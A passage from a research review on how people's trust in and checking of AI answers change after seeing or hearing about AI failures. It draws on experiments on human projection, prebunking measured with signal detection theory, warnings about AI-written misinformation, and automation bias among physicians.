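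This makes failures hard to learn from, because people seem to judge AI much as they judge one another. Someone who can't do simple sums probably can't do calculus either, but the same inference can be wrong for a machine. Dreyfuss and Raux call the habit "human projection". In their model, a person assumes that an AI system has a single level of ability in a subject and judges how hard a task is for it by this formula:

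perceived difficulty = *λ* × difficulty for humans + (1 − *λ*) × difficulty for the AI

If *λ* is 0, the person correctly judges what is hard for the AI, and if *λ* is 1, the person assumes that the same things are hard for the AI as for people.

Under this assumption, a mistake on an easy problem is much stronger evidence of low ability than a mistake on a hard one. Suppose a strong student gets 5% of easy problems and 40% of hard ones wrong, while a weak student gets 30% and 80% wrong. The weak student is six times as likely as the strong one to get an easy problem wrong, but only twice as likely to get a hard one wrong. A teacher who didn't know which student was which would be 86% sure that a student was the weak one after seeing a mistake on an easy problem, and 67% sure after a mistake on a hard one. This reasoning works for students, but it fails for AI if the AI gets easy and hard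 problems wrong equally often.

In August 2023, ChatGPT got 82% of 414 problems from international school mathematics tests right, missing about a fifth of both the problems people found easy and those they found hard. The 911 people who predicted its performance expected it to do worse on harder problems, but by about half as much as the 222 people who predicted another person's performance. For every 10-point rise in the share of people who got a problem wrong, the estimated chance of success fell by 3.2 points for ChatGPT and 6.5 points for a person. Participants also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after seeing it fail an easy problem than after seeing it fail a hard one.

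The habit extends beyond mathematics. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports that people's predictions of what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf were much closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's actual choice.

Practice can partly correct this. Dreyfuss and Raux had 117 people decide 60 times whether to give a mathematics problem to a human or an AI, and told them after each decision whether their choice had succeeded. Humans got 78% of "blue" problems and 23% of "green" problems right, while the AI got 66% of each type right, so the best strategy was to use the AI only for green problems.

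When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a person, 55% of participants ended up with the best strategy and 34% used the AI for everything. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", the figures were 73% and 15%. Most people could therefore learn a jagged pattern, at least under conditions that chatbot users don't have: only two types of problem, coloured labels for the types, and finding out the result every time.

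### How far one answer changes expectations

A wider survey suggests that seeing an AI fail at one task usually does little to change what people expect of it on unrelated tasks. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of people generalising from one question to another. The questions came from 79 language-model test sets, on subjects from law to logic puzzles. A participant estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. For most pairs of questions drawn at random, participants didn't revise their estimates.

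The researchers then looked for pairs that changed people's minds, and trained a small language model to predict which ones would. It predicted a 46% chance that people would change their minds after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. Both figures may be too high because the researchers deliberately trained the model on many pairs that were likely to change minds. The difference still fits the idea that people learn more from failures than from successes. In one example, a wrong answer in chemistry was likely to change expectations about a question on metabolism. In another, a right answer about a television comedy made no difference to expectations about arithmetic.

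This may be consistent with the results on school mathematics, where one answer readily changed people's expectations of another. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people generalise between abilities they think of as related, such as mathematics and physics, but not between mathematics and literature. A lawyer who catches a chatbot misquoting a statute may then doubt its other legal answers but still trust its arithmetic.

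People's sense of which tasks are related can mislead them. In two puzzles with almost the same wording, football teammates swapped positions and the language model Llama-2 had to work out where each of them ended up. It solved the first puzzle and failed the second. Participants who had seen it solve the first were more confident that it would solve the second.

Vafa and colleagues also scored eight language models on how well people's expectations matched the models' performance. If a person thinks the model will answer a question correctly with probability *b*, the score for that question is *b* if the answer is right and *α*(1 − *b*) if it is wrong, where *α* is how much more a wrong answer matters. The researchers average these scores and rescale them to run from 0 to 1. GPT-4 had the best score of the eight (0.569) when *α* was 1, which describes someone who uses the model whenever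 they think it is more likely to be right than wrong, but the worst (0.379) when *α* was 99, which describes someone who uses it only if they are 99% sure it is right.

The researchers conclude that more capable models can create false confidence, because people who see good answers expect good answers elsewhere too. The evidence is thin because the best score at *α* = 99 was only 0.392, the beliefs came from the trained predictor instead of from people, and all eight models are now several generations old. If the conclusion holds for newer models, a user who notices one failure among many impressive answers will have more reasons to trust the model on new tasks than to distrust it.

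### From one type of error to another

The closest research on whether a lesson about one type of error carries over to another is on resistance to attacks that the original lesson didn't mention, which inoculation researchers call cross-protection or umbrella protection. Komissarov relies on this idea in applying inoculation to AI, and cites Banas and Rains's finding that people also resist counterarguments that nobody had refuted for them.

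Protection can extend to other topics. Parker, Ivanov and Compton (2012), in *Inoculation's efficacy with young adults' risky behaviors*, gave young adults a message that prepared them to resist pressure to have unprotected sex. Among the 120 participants, the message also protected attitudes to binge drinking. *Examining the "Blanket of Protection" Conferred by Inoculation* (2016) had a more mixed result. Its 118 participants read either an inoculation message or a control message, then faced attacks on their attitudes to three related topics that the inoculation message had not covered. Those who read the inoculation message felt more threatened, argued back more and changed their attitudes less on two of the three topics. Arguing back seemed to be the main reason for the protection.

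Varied attacks don't necessarily weaken people's resistance more than repeated ones. In *Can Inoculation Withstand Multiple Attacks?*, Ivanov, Pfau and Parker (2009) found that people lost some of their protection after a second attack, whether or not it repeated the first one's content. But *Psychological inoculation against problematic social media use among adolescents* (2025) describes the wider findings as mixed, with some studies showing stronger resistance when the later arguments match the ones in the lesson.

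Prebunking studies also raise the question of whether a lesson works outside the setting where people learned it. *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* (Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden, 2022) found that playing *Bad News* for 15 minutes gave people some resistance to real viral misinformation. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (2025) argues that there is still surprisingly little evidence that such lessons work in real settings, because most experiments have tested only whether the basic method works.

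There is a more basic problem with applying cross-protection to AI errors. Participants in the experiments on sex and drinking already had an attitude to defend, and they could see the message attacking it. Having practised arguing back on one topic, they could do it on another. A bookkeeper looking at a misread invoice total has no argument to rebut, even if the last error made her wary. The sense of threat may carry over between types of error more easily than the ability to spot them. The Berlin experiments also suggest this, since students checked more carefully only for the function that had failed.

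### Wide opinions and narrow checking

These findings suggest that a failure lowers people's opinion of AI in general but makes them check its answers more carefully only on similar tasks. Someone who reads about Moffatt might think less of all chatbots, yet open the links under an answer only when asking about refunds.

But the two halves of this pattern come from different kinds of experiment. The studies on judging other systems had participants rate imaginary cases and did not measure checking. The Berlin studies measured checking, but with only one aid. Rating takes less effort than checking, so ratings might change more easily whatever the failure was. Studies that measured both opinions and behaviour are a better test.

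The most useful study is a field experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions. They showed 905 current or expecting parents real conversations in which Dewey had misunderstood a question. All the answers were equally useless, but some of the mistakes were understandable and others were baffling. For instance, if a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to fit the seat is an understandable mistake, while advice on baby food is a baffling one. The baffling mistakes reduced trust in Dewey 75% more than the understandable ones did.

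Here, the worse opinion also affected what people did. When offered a link to either Dewey or some parenting articles, 39% of those who had seen baffling mistakes chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the others. Afterwards, 1.3% and 3.3% respectively used it. Those percentages represent only about six and fifteen people, so the difference in later use is much less certain than the difference in links chosen.

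Other studies also found changes in behaviour, or at least in intentions, beyond the original failure. In a study by Pareek and colleagues, participants who saw a simulated AI mislabel familiar animals also followed it less on unfamiliar ones. Longoni and colleagues asked 201 people who had a child under 18 or were expecting one whether they would apply for a family benefit if they needed it. On a scale where 7 meant unlikely to apply, those who had read about a failed algorithm and expected their own state to use one averaged 3.97, compared with 2.93 for those who had read about a person. Expecting more errors explained only about 30% of that difference, and a quarter or less in two similar studies. Much of the reluctance may therefore come from not wanting an algorithm to handle the claim at all.

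The diagram-bidding experiment by Anthis and colleagues fits the original pattern better, because the difficulty of the failed diagrams slightly affected people's opinions of AI but had no significant effect on their bids.

A failure can change people's behaviour as well as their opinions on tasks where they have not seen the system fail. They may avoid the system or follow it less, and a bad general impression is enough for that. Checking also requires some idea of what might be wrong and where to look. But the evidence that checking stays limited to the kind of failure people have seen comes mainly from two small experiments with engineering students, and neither the parenting study nor the diagram study recorded whether people checked an answer before using it.

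## Do people judge better, or only suspect more?

As in the example of the bookkeeper's forty totals, counting how often people follow an AI system doesn't distinguish better discrimination from a shift in response bias. Some prebunking results have the same weakness. People who had just played *Bad News* rated misleading posts as less reliable, but they would also have done so if the game had made them distrust every post.

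Psychologists use signal detection theory to measure how well people judge separately from how readily they suspect. The theory grew out of studies of radar operators in the Second World War. An operator who reports every flicker on the screen will never miss an aircraft, but will constantly raise false alarms.

### Discrimination and bias in numbers

The theory assumes that each answer gives the user some impression of how trustworthy it is. Right answers make a better impression on average, but the impressions overlap because some right answers look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The user accepts every answer whose apparent trustworthiness is above some threshold. Learning to tell right answers from wrong ones reduces the overlap, while becoming more suspicious only raises the threshold.

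Let *H* be the share of right answers that a user accepts and *F* the share of wrong answers that the user accepts. Then:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

The function *z* turns a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 95% becomes about 1.64. Discrimination (*d*′) is 0 for someone who accepts right and wrong answers equally often. Response bias (*c*) is negative for someone who leans towards accepting answers and positive for someone who leans towards rejecting them.

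Suppose a chatbot gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. The table shows a user before a failure and two ways the same user might change afterwards. A correct decision means accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one.

| User | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *d*′ | *c* | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the failure | 95% (76) | 70% (14) | 1.1 | −1.1 | 82 |
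| Learned to discriminate | 90% (72) | 30% (6) | 1.8 | −0.4 | 86 |
| Only became suspicious | 75% (60) | 33% (about 7) | 1.1 | −0.1 | 73 |

Suspicion halves the number of wrong answers the user accepts, which is almost as large a reduction as learning to tell right answers from wrong ones would bring. But the suspicious user also rejects 20 right answers instead of 4, and so makes nine more mistakes overall than before the failure. Accepting every answer would have produced 80 correct decisions. Because *c* rises in both cases, a rise in *c* is not in itself a bad sign, but it is one when *d*′ stays the same.

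No other bar for accepting answers would have helped this user much either. With a *d*′ of 1.1 and four right answers in every five, anyone can make at most about 82 correct decisions out of 100. The user already favored acceptance by about the right amount, and could improve much only by getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Researchers now describe the goal as *appropriate reliance*. Under the definition that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts, people rely on AI appropriately when they can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and follow only the correct advice. Someone who follows all the advice of a very accurate system will get good results but doesn't meet this definition.

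### When suspicion pays

Counting correct decisions gives equal weight to accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one. If the first mistake is more than about 2.2 times as bad as the second, the suspicious user in the table is better off than before the failure.

For the bookkeeper, the ratio is much higher. Suppose her tool gets 20 totals in 100 wrong, and she spends one minute comparing each total she doesn't accept with its scan and fifteen minutes correcting each wrong total she accepts. With the acceptance rates in the table, she would spend 220 minutes checking and correcting before the failure. After it, she would spend 132 minutes if she only became more suspicious, and 112 if she learned to tell right totals from wrong ones. Comparing every total with its scan would take 100 minutes, so with a tool this inaccurate she would save time by checking them all instead of judging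 by eye which to accept.

*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) applies the same reasoning to ASHAs, community health workers in India. An ASHA who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training, supervisors and peers, but one who acts on a wrong answer may give a patient the wrong dose. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, argue that rejecting the truth can be the worse mistake. For example, they say people who reject sound evidence on COVID-19 vaccines endanger themselves and others, whereas the false belief that 5G towers cause the disease leads at worst to damaged towers.

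The two examples differ in what people have left once they reject the information. The ASHA still has good advice, but someone who dismisses the evidence on vaccines has nothing as good to replace it. Participants in the algorithm aversion experiments who rejected the model were also left with a worse alternative, their own forecasts.

### The reanalysis of two games

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham wanted to know whether games such as *Bad News* help people tell true news from fake or only make them more suspicious of all news. They used the original data from five papers, four on *Bad News* and one on *Go Viral!*, a five-minute game about COVID-19 misinformation. In all five papers, people had rated true and fake news items on a seven-point scale before and after playing.

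A seven-point scale has six places to draw a line between "true" and "false". The researchers calculated *H* and *F* for each line, plotted the six pairs as a curve and measured the area under it. This area is the chance that a randomly chosen true item is rated closer to "true" than a randomly chosen fake one, counting ties as half, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect judgment. Unlike *d*′, it doesn't require impressions of true and fake items to follow bell curves of equal width. The researchers also calculated a bias score from −1 to 1, where positive numbers mean a tendency to call items false.

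In one study, 96 people played the game *Bad News*. Their ability to tell true items from fake ones hardly changed (0.73 to 0.75), but their bias score, which measures the tendency to call items false, rose from 0.07 to 0.24. Neither measure changed significantly among 102 people who did not play. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham concluded that when the true and fake items were comparable, such games did not help people tell them apart and only made them more inclined to call everything false.

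Their figures are more mixed than that conclusion suggests. In eight before-and-after comparisons of people who played one of the games, discrimination rose by 0.01 to 0.03 in seven and stayed level in the eighth. In the five comparison groups, the change ranged from a fall of 0.01 to a rise of 0.02. Only three of the seven rises were statistically significant, but several of the studies had fewer than 100 players, probably too few to detect a gain this small.

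The largest dataset, from 13,564 players of *Bad News*, can also be read as evidence of better discrimination. After the game, players accepted fewer fake items and about as many true ones as before. The bias score also rose, but it rises whenever people reject more fakes, just as *c* rose for the chatbot user who learned to discriminate. The study had no comparison group and used only five news items. The researchers wrote the three fake items themselves and took the two true ones from real events, so players may have learned to spot the style of those fakes.

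A separate experiment supports the critics. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* reports that playing the game made people more inclined to call posts false but had little if any effect on their ability to tell true posts from false ones. It also raises the possibility that players found the posts no less believable and only used the rating scale differently.

### Larger analyses that disagree

*A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) answered the criticism with much more data, from 33 experiments with 37,025 people. Both games and videos made people better at telling reliable news from unreliable news, and people did not become more suspicious overall.

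*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a preprint that pools 30 experiments with 30,530 people, reaches the opposite conclusion. Inoculation, media literacy training and an exercise in writing letters to older relatives did not make people better at telling true information from false, but all three made them more inclined to judge information false.

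Only 729 of the 19,260 people in the preprint's main analysis had an inoculation lesson, according to its supplement. Their *d*′ was 0.002 higher than that of people who had no lesson, with a 95% credible interval from −0.127 to 0.144, so a modest gain or a modest loss is still possible.

Their *c* was 0.104 higher. Someone who had accepted 90% of true items and 30% of false ones would now accept about 88% and 26%. If half of the items were false, as they often are in experiments, this person would make slightly more correct decisions. If only a fifth were false, as in the chatbot example, they would make slightly fewer. So even if prebunking only raises suspicion, this much suspicion does little harm, and the harm depends on how much of what people see is false.

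The lesson can't be the reason for the improvement in discrimination after three to four weeks, which the preprint's abstract also reports. In the supplement, people who had no lesson gained 0.18 at four weeks, and those who had the lesson gained 0.22 less than they did.

Scoring methods may explain some of the disagreement. The preprint's method sorts every rating into "true" or "false", but the midpoint of a seven-point scale fits neither. Its researchers treated midpoint answers as missing and excluded the participants who gave them, and they lost 27.7% of participants overall. People who choose the midpoint are presumably unsure, and a lesson might affect them most. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham used curves that keep every rating, but the two analyses agree, so scoring can't be the whole explanation.

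Results also depend on what people have to recognise. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes five experiments in which a video helped people identify emotional manipulation but did not help them tell true content from false unless they first got a prompt to think about accuracy. The same lesson can therefore seem to work if the test contrasts manipulative posts with neutral ones, but not if it contrasts false headlines with true ones.

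Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, praises the open data and preregistration of the analysis by Simchon and colleagues, but points out that all 33 experiments come from the research group of inoculation's proponents. If the experiments share a flaw, such as fake items that are unrealistically easy to spot, adding more of them doesn't help. Stafford still moved back towards thinking that inoculation works.

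That seems about right for discrimination. The original game studies found small rises in the same direction as the larger analysis, and the preprint has too few inoculated people to rule out a small gain. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, people who had a lesson on accuracy got slightly better at recognising false statements in favour of delaying climate action (an effect of 0.11), but their judgments of true statements did not change appreciably. It is harder to say whether prebunking also makes people more suspicious. Simchon and colleagues found no such increase, and sample size can't explain why, because the bias score had risen clearly even among the 13,564 players.

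A fourth analysis could help, but it isn't finished. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, concluded from the 13 experiments they had processed by June 2025 that it was "not (yet) clear" whether interventions against misinformation improve discrimination or just increase scepticism. Those experiments tested measures such as warning labels and media literacy tips, but not inoculation. A 2026 list of working papers on Pfänder's website doesn't include a final result. The plan for the analysis, *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* (2024), also removes midpoint answers, but not the people who gave them.

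Pfänder and Altay had already found, across 67 papers, that people are good at telling true news from false but tend to be too suspicious. In 203 of 303 comparisons, people made more errors on true news than on false news. A lesson that makes them more suspicious would add to their more common mistake, which is disbelieving true news. With AI advice, how sceptical people are at first depends on the user and the task. The chatbot user in the example accepted nearly everything, but people in an experiment at Delft University of Technology were sceptical from the start.

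### Looking for faults in an AI system

*To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested whether people would rely on an AI system more sensibly after a session looking for its faults. For each of a series of hotel reviews, the 234 participants first decided alone whether a real guest had written it. They then saw the AI's verdict, with the words that had influenced it highlighted, and made a final decision. The AI, a text classifier rather than a chatbot, was right on eight of every ten reviews.

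Between two rounds of ten reviews, 177 of the participants did a "debugging" exercise on eight more reviews. They said whether the AI's verdict was correct, adjusted the highlighting where it seemed wrong, and then found out what they had missed. The AI was wrong on four of the eight. The other 57 judged the same number of reviews in the ordinary way, without feedback.

This is closer to inoculation than most AI failures are, because people saw the errors in a safe setting and got an explanation. The researchers expected it to help participants accept good advice and resist bad advice. The table shows the results overall and for the group that saw the AI's errors before its successes.

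| Measure | Overall, before | Overall, after | Errors first, before | Errors first, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took right advice after a wrong first decision | 38% | 30% | 43% | 29% |
| Kept a right first decision against wrong advice | 64% | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| Final decisions correct | 67% | 63% | 68% | 63% |

If the exercise had taught people to tell right advice from wrong, both of the first two measures should have risen. If it had only made them suspicious, they should have taken less right advice but kept more of their own right decisions. The group that saw errors first came closest to the second pattern, but its members rejected a good deal of useful advice and kept hardly any more of their own right decisions.

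Participants also seemed barely able to tell good advice from bad to begin with. When they disagreed with the AI, they took its advice 38% of the time if it was right and 36% of the time if it was wrong (they resisted the other 64%). Fake hotel reviews are hard to spot, and seeing the AI make mistakes did not give people a better way to tell which reviews were fake.

The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Of the overall changes, only the fall in correct decisions was statistically significant. Each round contained just two wrong verdicts, so participants had at most two chances per round to resist bad advice. The changes also did not differ significantly between the groups, including the one that did no debugging, so tiredness or boredom could explain part of the decline.

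The exercise was misleading about the AI's accuracy, because the AI was wrong half the time in the exercise but only a fifth of the time when participants went on to use it. He and colleagues chose this mix to avoid revealing how accurate the AI was. Participants across the whole study had already guessed that it was right on only about six reviews in ten. News coverage has a similar slant, since journalists rarely report an AI system's correct answers. People who learn about a system mainly from its failures are likely to underestimate it, and may then reject advice that is better than their own judgment.

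### What newer studies of AI advice measured

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how often people accept right and wrong AI answers both before and after a visible failure. Researchers have more often studied what helps people when an error appears. Several earlier studies listed in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) showed people wrong answers with or without an aid such as an explanation, a source, a disclaimer or a description of where the AI tends to fail.

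The closest older evidence on language-based systems comes from the betting game by Dhuliawala and colleagues. A run of confident errors by the system made people worse at telling when it was right.

In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), when people trusted an AI assistant less, they rejected more of its right advice (correlations between −0.74 and −0.90, depending on the task). When they trusted it more, they accepted more of its wrong advice (0.50 to 0.78). Trust therefore seems to act like the threshold in signal detection theory, so a failure that only lowers trust would lead people to accept less wrong advice but reject more right advice. However, these are correlations, and the researchers did not set out to compare people who had seen a failure with people who had not.

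People can judge AI answers better when they have more to go on than their general trust in AI. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with the help of two AI systems. They missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit from the AI and abandoned a right answer because of it 1.7% of the time, so rejecting good advice was the more common mistake. When both systems gave the same right answer, teams adopted it 82% of the time, compared with an average of 68%. When the systems disagreed, teams switched only 45% of the time, even if one was right.

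Agreement between the two systems was a useful clue, but not a safe one. When both gave the same wrong answer, teams that had started out right were misled more than 10% of the time. When one system agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team ignored the right answer in 64.5% of cases. Asking a second chatbot after one fails will help less than people expect if the two tend to make the same mistakes.

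Paying people for accuracy also seems to improve their judgment. In the preprint on prebunking, it raised their *d*′ by 0.20 without making them more suspicious, so some of them could evidently judge better than they normally bothered to. A failure that costs someone money might have a similar effect by giving them a reason to try harder.

*Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several ways of supporting people who make decisions with AI. People followed more of the AI's right suggestions and fewer of its wrong ones when it asked them questions about the decision. Showing them the AI's past performance did not have this effect, and they still tended to follow its wrong suggestions. People can use a record of past performance to estimate how often the AI will be wrong, but they also need a way to recognise which answers are wrong.

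## Does hearing about failures work like suffering one?

Almost everyone who knows about the chatbot's mistake on bereavement fares learned of it secondhand. Publicity could protect many people with little effort if hearing about a failure works as well as experiencing one; otherwise, each user may have to be misled once first. In the Berlin experiments, students who had only heard that the aid could fail missed its first silent fault far more often than students who had seen it fail. More recent experiments have tested warnings about AI-written text and AI advice. Most of these are general warnings that AI systems make mistakes, not accounts of a particular failure, so they only partly resemble news coverage.

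### A warning before a misleading article

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a warning could protect people from being misled by an article written by ChatGPT. Its two experiments had 1,223 participants, all in the United States. The article argued for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. The researchers had asked ChatGPT for a one-sided case and edited the result, as a propagandist might. Participants read the article, rated their agreement with seven statements about the theory, and then rated their trust in AI-generated information.

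In the first experiment, one group read a 174-word passage before the article. It explained that AI systems pick up biases from the human writing they learn from and can't tell accurate content from inaccurate. Another group saw ChatGPT's standard disclaimer after the article: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The passage lowered trust in AI information by about 0.4 standard deviations, but its readers agreed with the article's claims almost as much as people who hadn't read it. The disclaimer had no significant effect on trust or agreement.

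Spearing and colleagues suspected that the warned participants had become more sceptical but didn't know enough economics to see what was wrong with the arguments. In McGuire's terms, the participants had received a threat but no refutation, so the second experiment, with 620 people, added a correction. The new article contained seven arguments based on invented evidence, such as a fictitious professor's finding that tax incentives had raised innovation and patent filings by 30%. The warning, now 301 words long, explained that AI tools can invent statistics and studies and attribute them to real or fake experts. The 77-word correction came after the article. It said that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading, and it listed criticisms of the theory.

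The table shows the published test results converted to standard deviations, assuming equal group sizes. "Remaining influence" is how much more people who read the misleading article agreed with the statements than a comparison group that had not read it.

| What people read | Remaining influence | *p*-value of the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Article only | 0.85 | – |
| Warning, then article | 0.60 | 0.071 |
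| Article, then correction | 0.48 | 0.008 |
| Warning, article, correction | 0.20 | below 0.001 |

Only people who got both the warning and the correction were statistically indistinguishable from the comparison group. The best estimate is that about a quarter of the article's influence remained even for them, though the true figure could be anything from none to roughly half. Spearing and colleagues' conclusion that the combination eliminated the influence is therefore a little too strong.

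The warning in the second experiment probably had a small effect. On its own it reduced the article's influence by 0.25, and adding it to the correction reduced that influence by about another 0.28 (*p* = 0.047). These estimates are nearly the same, though only the second is statistically significant. With about 100 people in each group, an experiment would miss a real effect of that size more than half the time. The shorter warning in the first experiment reduced the article's influence by only about 0.07. The longer one may have worked better because it described the trick that the article used, but the difference could also be chance.

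People who got only the correction had just learned that an article by ChatGPT had misled them, which comes close to a visible failure. But their trust in AI information was not significantly lower than that of people who got no correction. Among people who had read the warning, the correction lowered trust further. Perhaps the warning led them to blame the AI rather than just one bad article.

All the warned participants read a misleading article, so the experiments can't show whether the warning would also have made them doubt an accurate one. It might have, since Spearing and colleagues cite studies in which people rated headlines as less accurate when they were labelled AI-generated, whether or not the headlines were true.

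### Warnings before a task that people can check

Shorter warnings did better in two of the three experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). Participants played clinicians diagnosing a fictitious disease by judging whether pictures of tissue contained more dark or light cells. A simulated AI displayed its answer above each picture. It classified 50 of the 60 samples correctly and misclassified all ten that had one particular 60:40 mix of colours. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

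In the first experiment, with 175 students, some participants read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and some read neither. In the second and third experiments, with 198 and 243 people, some read a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The third also had a group that read the warning but never had the AI's help. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of sample that the AI got wrong.

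| Experiment | What people read | Errors with the AI on | Errors with the AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

The first two experiments suggest that a sentence or two can cut errors by nearly half or more. In the first experiment, this caution didn't lead people to reject more good advice. When the AI was right, the informed group made about as many mistakes as the uninformed group. This suggests that informed participants were better at telling good advice from bad, but that is easy when people can see the right answer for themselves.

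Vicente and Matute recommend telling users a system's error rate instead of its accuracy, but their evidence for this is weak because the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly. The clearest difference was between the "20% wrong" group and the group that read nothing about accuracy, and it appeared only in the second half of the samples with AI help. By then the uninformed participants had begun to follow the AI more, while the others stayed about as careful as they were at the start. Learned carelessness would produce the same increase, and the warning seems to have prevented it for the few minutes the task lasted.

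In the third experiment, the same general warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. Warned or not, people who had its help made about eight times as many errors on these samples as people who worked alone. Vicente and Matute argue that the warning protected people once the AI was off, because only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the group that had never had help. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly, so this is at most weak evidence of protection.

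Participants who knew roughly how often the AI failed still followed some of its wrong recommendations. In the first experiment, those who had read nothing about its accuracy guessed afterwards that 22% of its recommendations had been wrong, close to the true 17%. They had still followed it on 29% of the samples it got wrong.

Medical students, who received no warning, did no better on this task. In *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025) gave it to 86 of them. Students who had the AI's help misclassified 35% of the samples it got wrong, compared with 1% for students working alone. After the researchers switched the AI off, the figures were 26% and 1%. The students who had used the faulty AI trusted AI advice on health no less than the others did.

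### Why the results differ

The most obvious difference between the two sets of experiments is whether people could check the answer. Anyone who doubted the AI's verdict on a tissue sample could look at the picture underneath. A reader who doubted the fictitious professor's patent figures had nothing to compare them with, and the experiment gave no reason to look for anything. Doubt can change a decision in the first case, but in the second it can't do so until a correction arrives.

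The warnings also differed in how directly they applied to what participants saw next. Participants who read "20% wrong" knew that roughly one in five verdicts from the system they were about to use would be wrong. The passage on AI text was about AI tools in general, so readers had to work out whether the article in front of them was one of the bad ones.

Other research on discrediting a source fits this explanation. Ecker, Prike and colleagues (2024), in *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation*, had 292 people read invented news stories. In one, a health researcher claimed that a blood pressure drug also treated menopause symptoms, and a gynaecologist then revealed that the researcher had not disclosed funding from the drug's maker. Such revelations reduced people's reliance on the false claim even without a correction, although a correction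 worked better and the two together worked best. These readers were given a reason to doubt one particular claim and were also told to disregard it, whereas a warning that AI systems can be biased is a reason to doubt all AI output slightly.

A second experiment by Ecker and colleagues more closely resembles news of AI failures, because it discredited some sources by pointing to their poor track records. This worked whether the source was a person or a media outlet, but less well for outlets. Nobody knows whether readers treat a chatbot more like a person or a newspaper in this respect.

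None of this explains why the same warning about the same tissue samples worked in the second experiment and hardly at all in the third. The warning may have helped more people notice the AI's mistakes in the second. In that experiment, 93% of the warned participants said afterwards that they had detected errors in the AI's recommendations, compared with 82% of the unwarned. In the third, the figures were 85% and 81%. If this explanation is right, warnings work by helping people notice errors they would have missed, so that they experience the AI's failures first-hand. Two experiments are too few to establish this, and people who resisted the AI may simply have been more likely to remember its mistakes.

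### Twenty hours of training

Does more thorough instruction work better than a warning that takes a minute to read? *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour AI course, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

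Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. The other half received unaltered recommendations. Three physicians scored the reasoning and the diagnosis in each answer without knowing which version the participant had received.

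Physicians given the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on average, and those given the unaltered ones scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases in the group given flawed recommendations and 90.5% in the other group. These averages include the three cases that the researchers did not alter. If the two groups did equally well on those, the unadjusted gap in overall score on the altered cases was about 23 percentage points.

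Both groups had taken the course, so the trial can't show what effect the course had. Untrained physicians might have scored 60% or 73% with the same flawed advice. The trial does show that physicians with 20 hours of training were still vulnerable to such advice.

The gap also combines the harm done by bad advice with the benefit of good advice, because on the altered cases one group had wrong advice while the other had sound advice. Even a physician who spotted a planted error and ignored it would have lacked the help the other group was getting. A third group working without AI would have separated the two effects. On the other hand, NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did may have been larger than the average.

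### Sceptical teachers and a harsh mark

News of AI failures could also gradually make a whole profession sceptical. An experiment with teachers in Greece gives some idea of how much general scepticism helps when an error is easy to see. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed each of 1,339 teachers a student's exercise with five answers, already marked right or wrong. The exercise came with a score of 5 out of 10, said to come from either a colleague or an AI grader. The fair score was 8 in one version, where four answers were right, and 2 in the other, where only one was. The teachers then gave their own grade.

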